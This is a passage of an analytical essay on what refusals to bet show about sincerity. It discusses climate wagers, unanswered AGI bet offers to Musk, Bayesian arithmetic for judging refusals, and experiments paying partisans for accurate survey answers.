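Other people would refuse whatever the terms. Rosser points out that some major world religions regard betting as evil. Islamic law forbids gambling, so an onlooker can learn nothing about the climate from a devout Muslim's refusal to bet on global temperature. Some journalists refuse for professional reasons, as the disputes over Silver's offer and prediction markets showed. Others object to the harm gambling does. Krugman observes in *America the Addicted* that smoking has become harder while gambling has become easier, since people who once had to travel to a racetrack or call a bookmaker can now bet on their phones. Someone who shares that concern may not want to set an example by betting in public.

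A principled objection should apply consistently. A person who cites religion to avoid a bet on inflation but buys lottery tickets probably has another reason. Rosser plays poker for money but has never bet on a forecast about politics, sport or the economy, and he admits that others may think this irrational. His position is at least consistent over time, and he states it without waiting for someone to propose a bet he might lose.

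Sumner says his distaste for betting is not ethical. Besides his personal reasons, he has what he calls a philosophical one, contempt for the "cult of prediction". He thinks asset prices and business cycles are mostly impossible to forecast, and that economists who compete at forecasting them are like statisticians who boast of being good at roulette. He fears that a fashion for betting encourages people to think economics is about prediction, when he believes it is about which policies work. This is a good reason to decline a bet on next year's share prices, but a weak reason to decline one on a forecast he has chosen to publish.

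Giving the stakes to charity may satisfy people who object only to profiting from someone else's loss. Those who object to any wager can instead publish a probability, a resolution criterion and a date, and let others score the result. A bluffer can do this without risking money, so a single forecast is weak evidence of sincerity, but someone who refuses even this can't give a dislike of gambling as the reason. Sumner made election forecasts of this kind without betting on them. Trump won both the presidency and the popular vote, which gives Sumner Brier scores of 0.06 and 0.25. The midpoints of the market ranges he recalls would have scored 0.14 and 0.53, which is worse on both questions.

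## The record of refusals and how much they tell

In June 2005 Annan published a list of climate sceptics who had refused to bet against the IPCC's forecast of warming. Galina Mashnich was on the list, but by the end of August she and Vladimir Bashkirtsev had agreed to bet him $10,000. Her earlier refusal was therefore not proof that she didn't expect cooling.

Onlookers often treat refusals as more conclusive than they are. Marginal Revolution's *Not putting their money where their mouths are* called the sceptics' failure to bet "telling", in the same post that announced Mashnich had accepted. How telling it was depends on whether the bets offered matched what the targets had claimed, and often they didn't.

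### The sceptics of 2005

In a post for PR Watch, Rampton names eight people who turned down such bets in 2005: Richard Lindzen, Patrick Michaels, Chip Knappenberger, Piers Corbyn, Myron Ebell, Zbigniew Jaworowski, Sherwood Idso and William Kininmonth. Counting Mashnich and Bashkirtsev, who accepted, ten named people were offered bets. Only a few of the eight who declined left a record of their reasons.

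Lindzen had said that warming and cooling were equally likely, but then insisted on odds of 50:1 in his favor. In the comments under his article, Annan wrote that he had offered 2:1 and that Lindzen would not lower his demand. Refusing 2:1 counts against Lindzen more than asking for 50:1 does, because someone who gave cooling a 50% chance would have expected to profit at 2:1. Lindzen may have refused in the hope that Annan would raise his offer.

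Michaels and Knappenberger had a better reason to decline. In December 1998 their newsletter, World Climate Report, had proposed a bet on the trend in satellite temperatures from 1998 to 2007, a period chosen to start in an exceptionally warm year. When Annan asked to take the bet in 2005, Knappenberger replied in the comments that Annan wanted to join "at halftime while holding the house to its pre-game line". More than half the data were in by then, so the original terms were no longer fair.

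Knappenberger then offered a bet at even odds over the next 20 years. His side would win if the world warmed by 0.25°C a decade or less, Annan's side would win at 0.40°C or more, and anything in between would be a draw. Annan declined because he too thought warming was unlikely to exceed 0.325°C a decade, the midpoint between the two thresholds. He was right to decline, as Gavin Schmidt gives the trend in NASA's data for 2001–2020 as 0.23°C a decade. Annan apologised for having left Knappenberger's name off his list of refusers, although by the same standard Annan was a refuser too.

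Ebell worked at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. In May 2005 the Guardian columnist George Monbiot challenged him on BBC radio to a £5,000 bet. The Mail & Guardian reports that Ebell declined it as too risky for a father with four university educations to pay for. Thirteen years later he told Waldman, "I didn't have any money to bet," and added that he was not "a well-funded climate alarmist". The two explanations are consistent, and Monbiot could have tested them by offering a much smaller bet, such as £50.

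Even that might not have produced a bet. According to James Annan's newsgroup post of the same morning, the proposed bet was on whether temperatures would rise over the coming decade, and Ebell agreed on air that they probably would. He therefore had no reason to bet against warming at even odds, whatever the stake. Listeners could learn his forecast from his answer and ignore the refusal.

Corbyn, a weather forecaster who confidently predicted cooling, is harder to excuse. The *betting update* quotes him as "happy to bet loads of money", so a dislike of gambling can't explain why William Connolley could not get him to agree to a bet. Other pundits announced that summer that they would take the cold side of a bet like Annan's. Chris Randles, a reader of Annan's blog, quickly agreed a £500 bet with one of them, but attempts to reach the others failed. A commenter who posted an offer on the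 conservative forum Free Republic reported that the site deleted it and banned him.

Bill Gray, a hurricane specialist, told a US Senate committee in 2005 that the globe would begin to cool "in the next 5 or 8 years or so". *Bill Gray won't bet on cooling* (2005), on Annan's blog, reports that Annan, Connolley and Brian Schmidt emailed him to propose bets and got no reply. A commenter later telephoned Gray and reported that he would not bet. Another commenter pointed out that a man in his seventies might doubt he would live to collect, a worry that yearly payments would have reduced.

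Tim Ball, a Canadian geographer, had claimed that the world would cool over the next 20 years. *Tim Ball Balks at Climate Change Bet* (2007), published by DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate denial, quotes his answer to a challenge to bet: "I don't bet on anything, it has nothing to do with science." If he really never bet, refusing this bet showed nothing about his view of the climate, and refusing more bets wouldn't either. DeSmog doesn't mention anyone checking whether he bet on other things.

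### Challenges before an audience

In April 2016 Marc Morano, who ran a sceptical website called Climate Depot, interviewed the television presenter Bill Nye to promote a film. Nye used the interview to offer him two bets worth $20,000 in total. According to DeSmog's *Climate Hustle’s Marc Morano Turns Down $20k Global Warming Bets* (2016), one was that 2016 would be among the ten hottest years on record, and the other that the 2010s would be the hottest decade. (Waldman describes the first as a bet that 2016 would be the hottest year of all, which was a good deal less certain.)

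Morano refused both bets. He told DeSmog that the official records always seemed to show the "hottest" year, and that with a strong El Niño under way "a bet on the obvious was silly". His forecast was the same as Nye's, and both predictions came true. Morano's claim was that the official records were untrustworthy, so his refusal is no evidence that he privately disbelieved it. However, his website had promoted several stories about global cooling in the preceding weeks, which does count against him. A bet on a satellite record that sceptics trusted would have tested whether he believed those stories.

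Nye offered Joe Bastardi similar terms for $10,000, and Bastardi didn't take the bet either. Yet Bastardi had already bet dinners with Zeke Hausfather on year-to-year cooling, so he appears in the record both as someone who bet and as someone who refused. Gavin Schmidt suggests that Nye's stake was too high for him. The dinner bet was also about five years old by then, and Bastardi may have learned from how it was going.

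*Can Monckton Put His Money Where Is Mouth Is* (Laden, 2013) reproduces a more elaborate refusal. In August 2013 Christopher Monckton, a British campaigner against climate policy, wrote that "a math geek with a track-record of getting stuff right" expected the world to cool by 0.5°C. Monckton said this could happen in two years but was "very likely by 2020". John Abraham, a professor at the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota, offered to bet him $1,000 that it would not happen within two years and another $1,000 that it would not happen by 2020. Monckton could choose the dataset and the starting year. Abraham proposed giving the money to charity, was willing to pay a third party in advance, and warned that he would publicise a refusal.

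Only the second bet tested what Monckton had written, because "very likely by 2020" implies a probability above 50%. A person can say that something "could happen in two years" while thinking it 10% likely, and should then refuse an even bet on it. Monckton replied that he had merely reported someone else's forecast, which is true, although he had vouched for the forecaster.

Monckton then described what he called symmetrical terms, under which his side would win if the world cooled by 0.5°C by 2020, the other side would win if it warmed by 0.5°C, and otherwise nobody would pay. Someone who thinks the cooling is 80% likely expects to gain $600 from Abraham's second bet and $800 from Monckton's version, so he should welcome either. Someone who thinks temperatures will hardly change expects to lose nearly $1,000 on Abraham's bet and nothing on Monckton's. Monckton had replaced a bet that would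 cost a bluffer money with one that would almost certainly be a draw. The rest of his reply was abuse and talk of libel. By 2020 the world had warmed by about a third of a degree, so he would have lost both of Abraham's bets and drawn his own.

### Refusals on the other side

Like sceptics, climate scientists sometimes decline bets. In May 2008, German climate scientists led by Noel Keenlyside published a forecast in *Nature* that natural variation would briefly offset global warming. They expected the decades 2000–2010 and 2005–2015 both to be slightly cooler than 1994–2004. Six scientists writing on RealClimate (Rahmstorf, Mann and colleagues, 2008) offered to bet €2,500 against each forecast. They proposed using the same dataset as the forecast, with a neutral arbiter, and cancelling the bet if a large volcano erupted or a meteorite struck. They wrote that if Keenlyside's group declined,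 one would have to question how much faith it had in its own work.

The group declined the offer, and Gavin Schmidt says the proposers would have won easily. But the first bet was a poor test of whether the group believed its forecast. The two decades it compared share four years, which cancel out, so the result depended on the first six years of the earlier decade and the last six of the later one. More than half of those last six years had already passed. One RealClimate reader thought only "a sucker" would take the forecast's side, because the warmer decade already had an almost insurmountable lead.

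The second bet was fairer because only two and a half of its ten years had passed. But a scientist who publishes a best estimate of slight cooling may think cooling is only slightly more likely than warming. At a 55% chance of cooling, the expected gain from a €2,500 bet is €250, hardly enough to make up for a public quarrel with colleagues. Stefan Rahmstorf said in the comments that he would bet only with people he respected, and that the offer was meant to signal to the public that climate scientists disagreed about this forecast. The offer could do that even if no one accepted it.

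Al Gore's refusal to bet with Scott Armstrong is even less informative. Gavin Schmidt says Gore ignored the offer, but Armstrong says Gore declined after a series of emails. According to Armstrong, as reported by Fox News, the reason was that "Mr. Gore simply does not wish to participate in a financial wager." The physicist Mark Boslough argues in HuffPost that Gore had nothing definite to accept, because Armstrong had not named the ten weather stations or the climate model whose forecasts would compete with his. A politician who was certain of global warming could reasonably have turned down such an indefinite offer.

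Annan has also refused a bet on warming. After failing to pay the $10,000, Bashkirtsev proposed a new bet for $100,000 over another eight years. Annan told Waldman that he declined because he didn't think he would ever be paid. Someone who knew only that a leading climate scientist had refused a $100,000 bet on continued warming might have concluded that he was no longer confident it would continue.

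### Musk's silence

In 2022 Elon Musk said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI as powerful and flexible as human intelligence, would most likely arrive by 2029. Gary Marcus drafted a $100,000 bet against it. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, list five tests, of which AI would have to pass three. The tests are to explain what is happening in a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and convert mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the stake, and other supporters raised the pool to $500,000. Musk did not reply.

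That bet would still be running. Four of the five tests need no robot, and AI systems now write long programs and convert many proofs into checkable form, so Marcus's side looks much riskier than it did in 2022. Marcus would probably disagree, given how strictly he counts the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage.

In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus (2024) offered to bet him $1 million that it would not be, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. Musk again said nothing. This time the deadline has passed, and he would have lost. *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* (Marcus, 2024) points out that the sceptics needed only one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not, and at the end of 2025 there was still plenty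 of such work.

Musk's silence suggests little more than that he would not defend his guess on Marcus's terms. Marcus himself wrote, "If I were Elon, I wouldn't take the bet either," and a prediction market set up by one of his readers gave a 93% chance that Musk would not take it. The money gave Musk no reason to accept, since Wadhwa and Marcus themselves called half a million dollars "chump change" for him, so the main result of accepting would have been publicity for a critic.

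Marcus later found an opponent in Brundage. Both say they took the tasks for their bet from Marcus's earlier proposals, leaving out those that depended on advances in hardware. Musk had ignored Marcus's proposals, but Brundage, who had a professional interest in the subject, accepted a bet based on them once he had a say in the terms.

### The arithmetic of a refusal

To learn anything from a refusal, an onlooker needs to know how often sincere people accept that kind of offer and how often insincere people do. Suppose 10% of sincere claimants and 2% of insincere ones accept a public challenge. Out of 1,000 of each, 900 sincere and 980 insincere claimants refuse. An onlooker who initially thought sincerity and insincerity equally likely should put the chance of sincerity at 900 / 1,880, or 48%, after a refusal, and at 100 / 120, or 83%, after an acceptance.

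If the stakes are small, a third party holds them, and the person challenged can negotiate the odds, both sincere and insincere people should accept more often, especially the sincere ones. If 60% of sincere people and 10% of insincere people accept, a refusal lowers the chance that someone is sincere from 50% to 31%.

| Sincere people who accept | Insincere people who accept | Chance of sincerity after acceptance | Chance of sincerity after refusal |
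|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 2% | 83% | 48% |
| 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

The first row represents an offer so unattractive or hostile that hardly anyone would accept it, whatever they believed. The last row could represent a small bet without escrow, which bluffers accept because they don't intend to pay.

All of these rates are assumptions. Nobody can estimate them from the cases above without knowing which refusers were sincere. A researcher would first need a separate measure of belief, such as private choices between bets and lotteries like those in Heath and Tversky's experiments, and would then offer bets to people who had made the same claim in public, assigning hostile and friendly terms at random and recording every answer. The experiment would have to be large, because at the rates in the second row, 100 sincere and 100 insincere people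 would accept only about a dozen bets in total.

The more common refusals are, the less a single refusal can raise the probability that the target is insincere. If a fraction R of all targets refuse, a refusal can multiply that probability by at most 1/R, however often sincere and insincere targets each refuse. It reaches this maximum only if every insincere target refuses. Musk's refusal was 93% likely beforehand, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that he was bluffing could raise it to 54% at most (0.50 / 0.93).

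Several refusals together can be stronger evidence of insincerity than one. Suppose, artificially, that the eight refusers of 2005 were either all sincere or all insincere, and that each decided independently. Their refusals would then lower the chance of sincerity from 50% to 34% at the rates in the second row, and to less than 1% at the rates in the third. But refusals of much the same bet from the same proposer are not independent, because if Annan's terms or manner put one person off, they probably put off others.

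The record is also selective, because proposers choose whom to challenge and have more reason to publicise a refusal than an acceptance. If 20 of 100 offers lead to bets, and proposers write about every refusal but only a quarter of the acceptances, readers will see 80 refusals and 5 bets and conclude that about 6% of offers are accepted. This distorts any estimate of the rates, but doesn't change what a particular refusal shows about the person who refused.

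Chris Hope's bet shows how hard it is to count refusals. He offered a £1,000 bet to a whole conference of sceptics, and two people accepted. Nobody seems to have counted the rest, but E&E News reports Hope's statement that the columnist James Delingpole was there and declined, so Delingpole is on record as refusing while the others who didn't accept are not. Other negotiations never reach an answer. Steve Kirsch and Saar Wilf spent a year failing to agree on judges for a bet about COVID vaccines, and recording either of them as having refused would be arbitrary.

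### Caplan's knaves

Caplan draws a much stronger conclusion from refusals. In Econlib (2016), he calls intellectuals who won't bet on their beliefs "tricksters, frauds, phonies, eels, and blowhards". He says he used to think that people who bet were fools, but now thinks that "people who don't bet are knaves".

Caplan has estimated that even a small sum deters more than 95% of the people who disagree with him, so a refusal is weak evidence that someone is a knave. If 95% of people refuse, one refusal can raise that probability from 50% to 53% at most. For Caplan to be 90% sure after a refusal, he must have been at least 86% sure before he made the offer. He may have had good reasons for such a low opinion of intellectuals, but they must have come from something other than the refusals.

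Some of Caplan's readers defended a narrower claim. One said he meant people who profess great certainty and then won't risk even a tenner on it. Another reported that it was "like pulling teeth" to get people to give 10:1 odds on a $10 bet moments after they had said they were 100% certain. This is the best case for Caplan, because the claim is extreme and the stake is too small for risk aversion to matter. But people often say "certain" when they mean something less, and that kind of exaggeration is much less serious than fraud.

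A third reader made the moral argument that if people aren't confident enough in a belief to overcome their own aversion to risk, they shouldn't insist that others take risks based on it, least of all through laws that restrict their freedom. This has some force against someone who says that a policy will certainly work, but it fails when the policy is a precaution. A town can sensibly build a wall against a flood that it thinks is 10% likely, and the engineer who recommends the wall should refuse an even bet that the flood will come. For the same reason, Gore didn't have to think rapid warming was more likely than not to want to prevent it.

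The most useful comment was that people plead risk aversion if the stake is large and call it meaningless if it is small, but they are "free to make a counteroffer". A counter-offer reveals more than a plain refusal because it contains numbers. Knappenberger's counter-offer showed that he and Annan did not disagree about the next 20 years, and Monckton's showed that he wanted protection if the cooling he had publicised did not arrive.

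### Doubting a theory and forecasting its opposite

Risbey and colleagues apply a similar argument to sceptics as a group. They write that contrarians' resistance to the theory of greenhouse warming must be "not as strong as claimed", because so few people have bet against it, and that the gap between contrarians and the IPCC "may be largely posturing". They add that contrarians are at least rational not to bet, since they would lose.

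One of the bets behind this argument is the Center for Inquiry's offer to bet that each new 30-year average temperature would be higher than the last. HuffPost describes a series of these offers for $25,000, first to the Heartland Institute, a think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, then to anyone, and then to Armstrong for the year 2017. A 30-year average rises whenever the new year is warmer than the one that drops out, so Armstrong could win only if 2017 was no warmer than 1987. By then the world had warmed by more than half a degree since 1987. A sceptic who sincerely believed that warming had just stopped for good would still have expected to lose the bet every year until the 2040s, so refusing it is no sign of posturing.

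A more general problem is that bets on temperature don't directly test the theory's claims about causes. A reader of Annan's 2005 article gave the example of a friend who says he can bring rain by singing and dancing. If the forecast already gives an 80% chance of rain, you would be unwise to bet against it, even if you don't believe the dance works. Many sceptics, the reader wrote, believe that the world is warming naturally. RealClimate replied that natural influences alone would have cooled the planet slightly during the twentieth century. That is a good argument against the belief, but someone who still holds it has no reason to bet on cooling.

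A fairer test would use a quantity for which the explanations predict different results. Greenhouse theory predicts that the upper atmosphere will cool while the surface warms, whereas a brighter sun should warm both. People who attribute the warming to the sun could bet on the upper atmosphere warming without forecasting a colder world.

The argument of Risbey and colleagues is strongest for people who forecast cooling and then turned down an even bet on it, as Gray and Ball did, and strongest of all for Corbyn, who had said he was eager to bet. But other people who expected cooling did bet. In 2008 Roger Cohen, a retired ExxonMobil executive, offered to bet anyone $5,000 that 2017 would be cooler than 2007. Richard Grossman, a gynaecologist in Colorado, accepted, and Cohen conceded two years early. In comments on Gavin Schmidt's article, Brian Schmidt reports winning the first stage of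 a bet with David Evans that has stages of 10, 15 and 20 years. A Swedish reader describes there a bet with the blogger Per Welander, who won the first five-year round and lost the second before he died.

About a dozen named people bet against warming, including Ellsaesser, Whitehouse, Mashnich, Bashkirtsev, Rudge, Plimer, Gosselin and Bastardi. About as many named sceptics refused to bet. Most people who publicly doubted warming were never offered a bet, so neither list shows what they would have done.

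## Whether money changes what people say they believe

Tim Ball and Christopher Monckton made their claims about global cooling before anyone challenged them to bet, so their refusals don't show what they would have forecast if money had been at stake from the start. To test the effect of money, experimenters can ask two similar groups the same question and pay only one group for correct answers. Experimenters have mostly studied how much people think they know and what supporters of rival parties say about facts.

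### Confidence in one's own answers

In "Knowing with Certainty" (1977), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to answer general-knowledge questions and state the odds that each answer was right. People who gave very long odds were wrong far more often than those odds implied. The researchers then offered a gamble based on the stated odds, and many people agreed to play, although they would have lost money. Someone who gives odds of 50:1 but is right only 90% of the time loses an average of $4.10 on each bet of $50 to win $1. The participants were evidently sincere, and the prospect of losing money didn't correct their overconfidence.

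Blavatskyy (2008), in *Betting on own knowledge*, seems to have found the opposite. He gave 48 students at the University of Zurich ten questions, such as how many symphonies Beethoven wrote, each with five possible answers. Each student then chose between two ways to try for a prize of 50 Swiss francs, about $39. In one, a question was drawn at random from the ten, and the student won if they had answered it correctly. The other was a lottery whose chance of winning equalled the share of questions the student had got right, but Blavatskyy didn't tell students how he had set it. A student with six correct answers saw a 60% lottery, and had a reason to prefer it only if they thought they had got fewer than six right.

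Thirty-one students (65%) chose the lottery, which Blavatskyy counts as underconfidence. Fourteen (29%) bet on their own answers, and three said the options were equally good.

The same person could produce both results. Suppose a student answers ten questions. She is certain of five answers and gets four right. She gives herself a 20% chance on each of the other five and gets two right. She expects six correct answers and gets six, so she would show no overconfidence in the choice Blavatskyy offered. But she would lose heavily if she gave long odds on the five answers she felt certain of, the kind Fischhoff and his colleagues asked people to gamble on.

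Blavatskyy also had no unpaid group, so his experiment can't show that money made anyone less confident. Some students may have preferred the lottery because they disliked betting on an unknown probability, as many of Heath and Tversky's students did when the subject was unfamiliar. He measured this dislike separately and found no link with the students' choices, but the group was so small that he could have detected only a strong link.

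Payment can also distort the answers. Blavatskyy describes a 2006 experiment in which Cesarini and colleagues asked people for ranges that were 90% likely to contain the answers to ten questions. The researchers later paid about $6 each time someone correctly judged whether an answer fell inside the range. Overconfidence fell by about 65%, but the researchers had also begun asking about frequencies instead of probabilities, so money may explain only part of the fall. One student guessed what was coming and gave nine enormous ranges and one exact figure, so nine of the ten would almost certainly contain the answer. He looked perfectly calibrated, but his ranges did not show how confident he was.

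### Confidence about being better than others

In *Overconfident*, Hoelzl and Rustichini (2005) studied how people think they compare with others. Groups of at least seven people, recruited on a university campus, voted on whether a bonus should go to the better half of the group in a vocabulary test or to anyone who rolled a 4, 5 or 6 on a die. Everyone took the test and rolled the die whatever the vote, so nobody could vote to avoid the work. Some groups had an easy test and others a hard one, and some voted on real money and others on imaginary money.

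Someone who wants the bonus should vote for the test if they think they have more than a 50% chance of finishing in the top half. Most people voted for the test in three of the four conditions, but a majority preferred the die when the test was hard and the money was real.

That is consistent with Fischhoff's result, because people can overestimate their own score while underestimating their rank. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (Protte, 2025) notes that this combination is common on hard tasks. A person who expects 8 correct answers out of 20 and gets 6 has overestimated his score, but he may assume everyone else did better.

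The vote may not reveal a mistake. Hoelzl and Rustichini showed people two sample questions, with the answers, before they voted. Suppose 100 people take an easy test, and 80 of them can answer both samples, including all 50 who will finish in the top half. Each of the 80 has a 50/80, or 62.5%, chance of being in the top half, so all 80 should vote for the test. If the test is hard, perhaps only 20 people can answer the samples, and all 20 will finish in the top half. The other 80 are competing for the remaining 30 places, so each has a 37.5% chance and should vote for the die. The test gets 80% of the votes in the first case and 20% in the second, even though everyone has judged their chances correctly. The economists Benoît and Dubra made the general argument in 2011.

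This reasoning explains why difficulty matters but not why money does. People may have enjoyed betting on themselves when the bonus was imaginary and become more realistic when it was real. Or real money may have made a known 50% chance more attractive to people than a chance they didn't know, a possibility that Hoelzl and Rustichini acknowledged.

Protte repeated the experiment online and found that nearly three-quarters of participants preferred the test. He suspected that the original die roll appealed to people partly because one person's win took nothing from anyone else, but the votes hardly differed between the die roll and a lottery with a fixed number of winners. People who expected to do well, or who had got the sample questions right, were more likely to choose the test. Some also had views about how a bonus should be awarded, or said they liked having control over the result,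 so betting on oneself can reflect a preference for control as well as confidence.

### Paying partisans for correct answers

People's answers to political surveys may not be sincere. US unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, under the Republican president Ronald Reagan. In a 1988 survey, more than 80% of strong Republicans said it had fallen, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. The Democrats may have been misinformed, or they may have known better and not wanted to give Reagan credit.

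In *You Cannot be Serious* (2015), Prior, Sood and Khanna tried to distinguish these explanations using two nationally representative surveys, with 618 respondents in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Each survey had five questions about matters such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, with time limits to discourage people from looking up answers. A randomly chosen group earned $1 for each correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008. In 2008 another group received no money but read an appeal to answer as accurately as possible.

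Prior and colleagues measured bias as the share of answers that were wrong in favor of the respondent's party, minus the share wrong in the opposite direction. Over both surveys, payment reduced this bias from 11.5 to 6.1 percentage points. The table shows the 2008 results for partisans whose questions did not mention President George W. Bush.

| Group | Wrong in own party's favour | Correct | Wrong in the other direction | Bias |
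|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 points |
| $2 per correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 points |
| Appeal for accuracy | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 points |

The free appeal reduced bias about as much as the money did, but it barely increased the share of correct answers. Some people stopped erring in their party's favour and erred the other way instead. The gap between parties can therefore narrow without anyone being better informed. The combined reduction of 5.4 points has a standard error of 2.6, so the true effect of payment could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 10 points.

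*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) describes two experiments with similar results. In the first, part of a national survey in 2008, each correct answer improved a respondent's chance of winning an Amazon gift card. Prior and colleagues say this reduced the gap between Republicans and Democrats by slightly more than half. In the second, which used online workers in 2012, the researchers also paid some people for answering "don't know", and the gap shrank further.

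To see why paying for "don't know" makes a difference, suppose a correct answer pays $1 and a Republican has no idea which of five answers is right. Each answer earns him 20 cents on average, so even the slightest pleasure in flattering his party will decide which one he picks. Raising the reward for a correct answer won't change that, because it raises the average payoff of every answer equally. But if "don't know" pays 30 cents, he will choose it unless flattering his party is worth more than 10 cents to him.

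Bullock and colleagues concluded that the gulf between the parties "may be more illusory than real", and found that people often recognise how little they know. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013) went further, taking an early version of the research as evidence that respondents "don't actually believe what they say". *Expressive Survey Responding*, a critical review, describes how influential this view became. But it doesn't fit the Republican in the example, who has no real belief about the answer to hide.

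### Why payment narrows the gap

People who change their answers when paid to be correct may have first given the answer that favored their side, and now report what they already believed. They may also think harder and change their minds. Or they may keep their belief but give the answer they expect the researcher to count as correct. For example, someone who thinks the government fakes its unemployment figures can still earn $2 by repeating the official figure.

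The experiments with Prior's economic questions can't fully separate people reporting facts they would otherwise withhold from people trying harder to remember. The median time people spent on the screen was 9 seconds without an incentive, 22 seconds with the appeal and 30 seconds with money. The extra time could reflect harder thinking or the longer instructions that the last two groups had to read. The incentives worked mainly on people who knew a lot about politics, which fits either explanation because these people had more inconvenient facts to withhold and also more to remember when they tried harder.

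The free appeal may also have worked because respondents guessed what the researchers wanted. It told them that the government gathers statistics about the economy and that the questions had right and wrong answers, which strongly hinted that the government's figures would count as correct.

Better designs would test each explanation separately. To test whether thinking time matters, researchers could make an unpaid group wait 30 seconds before answering. If the gap narrows as much as it does with payment, extra thought is probably enough to explain the effect of payment. To stop people from guessing the payer's opinion, researchers can pay for predictions of an event that everyone will recognise when it happens.

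### Election fraud and COVID-19

Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, studied the false claim that fraud cost Donald Trump the 2020 presidential election. Trump's allies predicted that evidence of fraud would keep him in office in January 2021 and, when it didn't, that it would return him to office in August. Graham and Yair let people bet on whether he would be president on the predicted date. Someone who predicted his return only to show support would have a reason to bet against it, and everyone would know who was president without having to trust the researchers.

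The first survey, in late November 2020, had 1,049 respondents, nearly all of them Republicans. Graham and Yair estimate that about 80% of the Republicans who predicted Trump would overturn the result were sincere. The second survey, in July 2021, had 4,885 respondents from both parties. Graham and Yair estimate that more than 90% of the Republicans who predicted his reinstatement were sincere. These Republicans may have been more committed, since they still expected his return after the first prediction had failed in January.

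The bets are a better test of whether people believe the predictions than of whether they believe the claim of fraud. A person could sincerely believe that fraud decided the election and still bet against Trump's return because she expected the courts to ignore the evidence. Graham and Yair therefore used other methods to measure belief in the fraud claim. In one, they asked people how many statements on a list they agreed with, but not which ones. A random half saw a list with an extra statement about fraud. If the average count is 2.1 without that statement and 2.5 with it, about 40% of people agree with it, but nobody can tell which people do.

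The researchers also asked some people to say what they really believed, whatever their feelings about those involved. Republicans' average belief in fraud, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.404 without this request and 0.005 lower with it. The standard error was 0.019, so the request could have reduced professed belief by up to a tenth of that average, but not by much more. The other methods produced no clear evidence of insincerity either. The published version, *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* (2024), adds a third request for honesty and reaches the same conclusion.

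Some people endorsed the claim sincerely without being sure of it. Only about half of those who endorsed it were confident it was true, while the rest thought it was probably true. A prize for choosing the right side can't distinguish these groups, so researchers would need to vary the odds.

Fahey (2022), in *The Big Lie*, ran survey experiments on election fraud and COVID-19. He encouraged some people to be accurate and let others express related feelings, so that they would have less reason to express those feelings through their answers about facts. Neither approach reduced the mistaken beliefs that Republicans professed.

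These results don't overturn the earlier ones, because the questions were different. Many people have some idea of the unemployment rate and can suppress it when it embarrasses their party, but a Republican who had heard for months that the election was stolen may have had no contrary belief to suppress. In *Trump's Big Lie*, Graham argues that polls exaggerate belief in misinformation on most issues, because people express loyalty or pick whatever sounds plausible, but calls belief in election fraud a rare exception.

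### The economy after Trump's return

Graham later applied the same idea to the kind of economic questions where payment had once worked. After Trump won the 2024 election, Republicans became much more positive about the economy and Democrats much more negative. In April and May 2025, Graham recruited more than 2,800 American adults and asked them to predict the government's unreleased figures for growth, unemployment and inflation (Dolan, 2025, *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*). He offered a randomly chosen group of them a $2 bonus for a correct prediction.

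Without the bonus, Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more optimistic than Democrats. With it, the gap was 0.38, a reduction of about 14% that could easily have occurred by chance. When Graham instead grouped the predictions as better, the same or worse, the gap did not shrink.

People who could earn the bonus spent longer on the questions and were more likely to switch to another browser window, presumably to look things up. They seem to have tried harder without moving closer together. Graham also asked people to write down their thoughts before predicting, and the bonus barely changed what they wrote. These results are evidence against the idea that extra thought generally reduces partisan differences. Because nobody yet knew the answers in this study, the results also fit the suspicion that some of the narrowing in older studies came from people giving answers they expected the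 researchers to accept.

A $2 bonus may have been too small to stop people from giving answers that favor their party, though. Suppose a person's honest best guess has a 20% chance of being exactly right, while his party's preferred figure has a 10% chance. Answering honestly then earns him only 20 cents more on average. Prior's questions had the advantage that someone who already knew the answer could be nearly certain of being paid.

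Graham told Dolan that about 40% of the published estimates of how money affects people's stated beliefs show no effect. Some of those studies were probably too small to detect one, but the figure is a reason not to assume that partisans generally say things they don't believe.

### Bets on climate for the public

Lewandowsky, Risbey and Boslough applied the idea to climate change in a 2016 conference presentation, *Using bets to reveal people's opinions on climate change*. The experiments on elections, COVID-19 and the economy can't show what a similar offer would reveal about the public's views on global warming.

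Even if researchers asked about future temperatures, people could still have reason to guess what the payer will count as correct. Someone like Marc Morano, who distrusted the official records, would still predict warming if paid to forecast NASA's figure. The gap between his answer and a climate scientist's would disappear, even though neither had changed his mind or admitted to bluffing. Researchers could reduce this problem by letting people choose a temperature record they trust before predicting. They would also have to ask separately about the causes of warming, which a temperature forecast doesn't test.

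### From a survey bonus to a public bet

People in the political surveys could earn a bonus but could not lose their own money. Bullock's respondents did not literally "pay", although the title of the Marginal Revolution post suggests they did. Someone who is 60% sure of a claim should always accept the offer of a free prize if the claim proves true, but may sensibly refuse to risk $1,000 on it at even odds. A survey can therefore show that someone sincerely holds a belief without showing that they would bet on it.

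People may suspect a trap when an opponent offers them a bet, but a researcher who offers everyone the same bonus gives them no reason to suspect one. Someone might therefore decline a bet but answer sincerely for a bonus.

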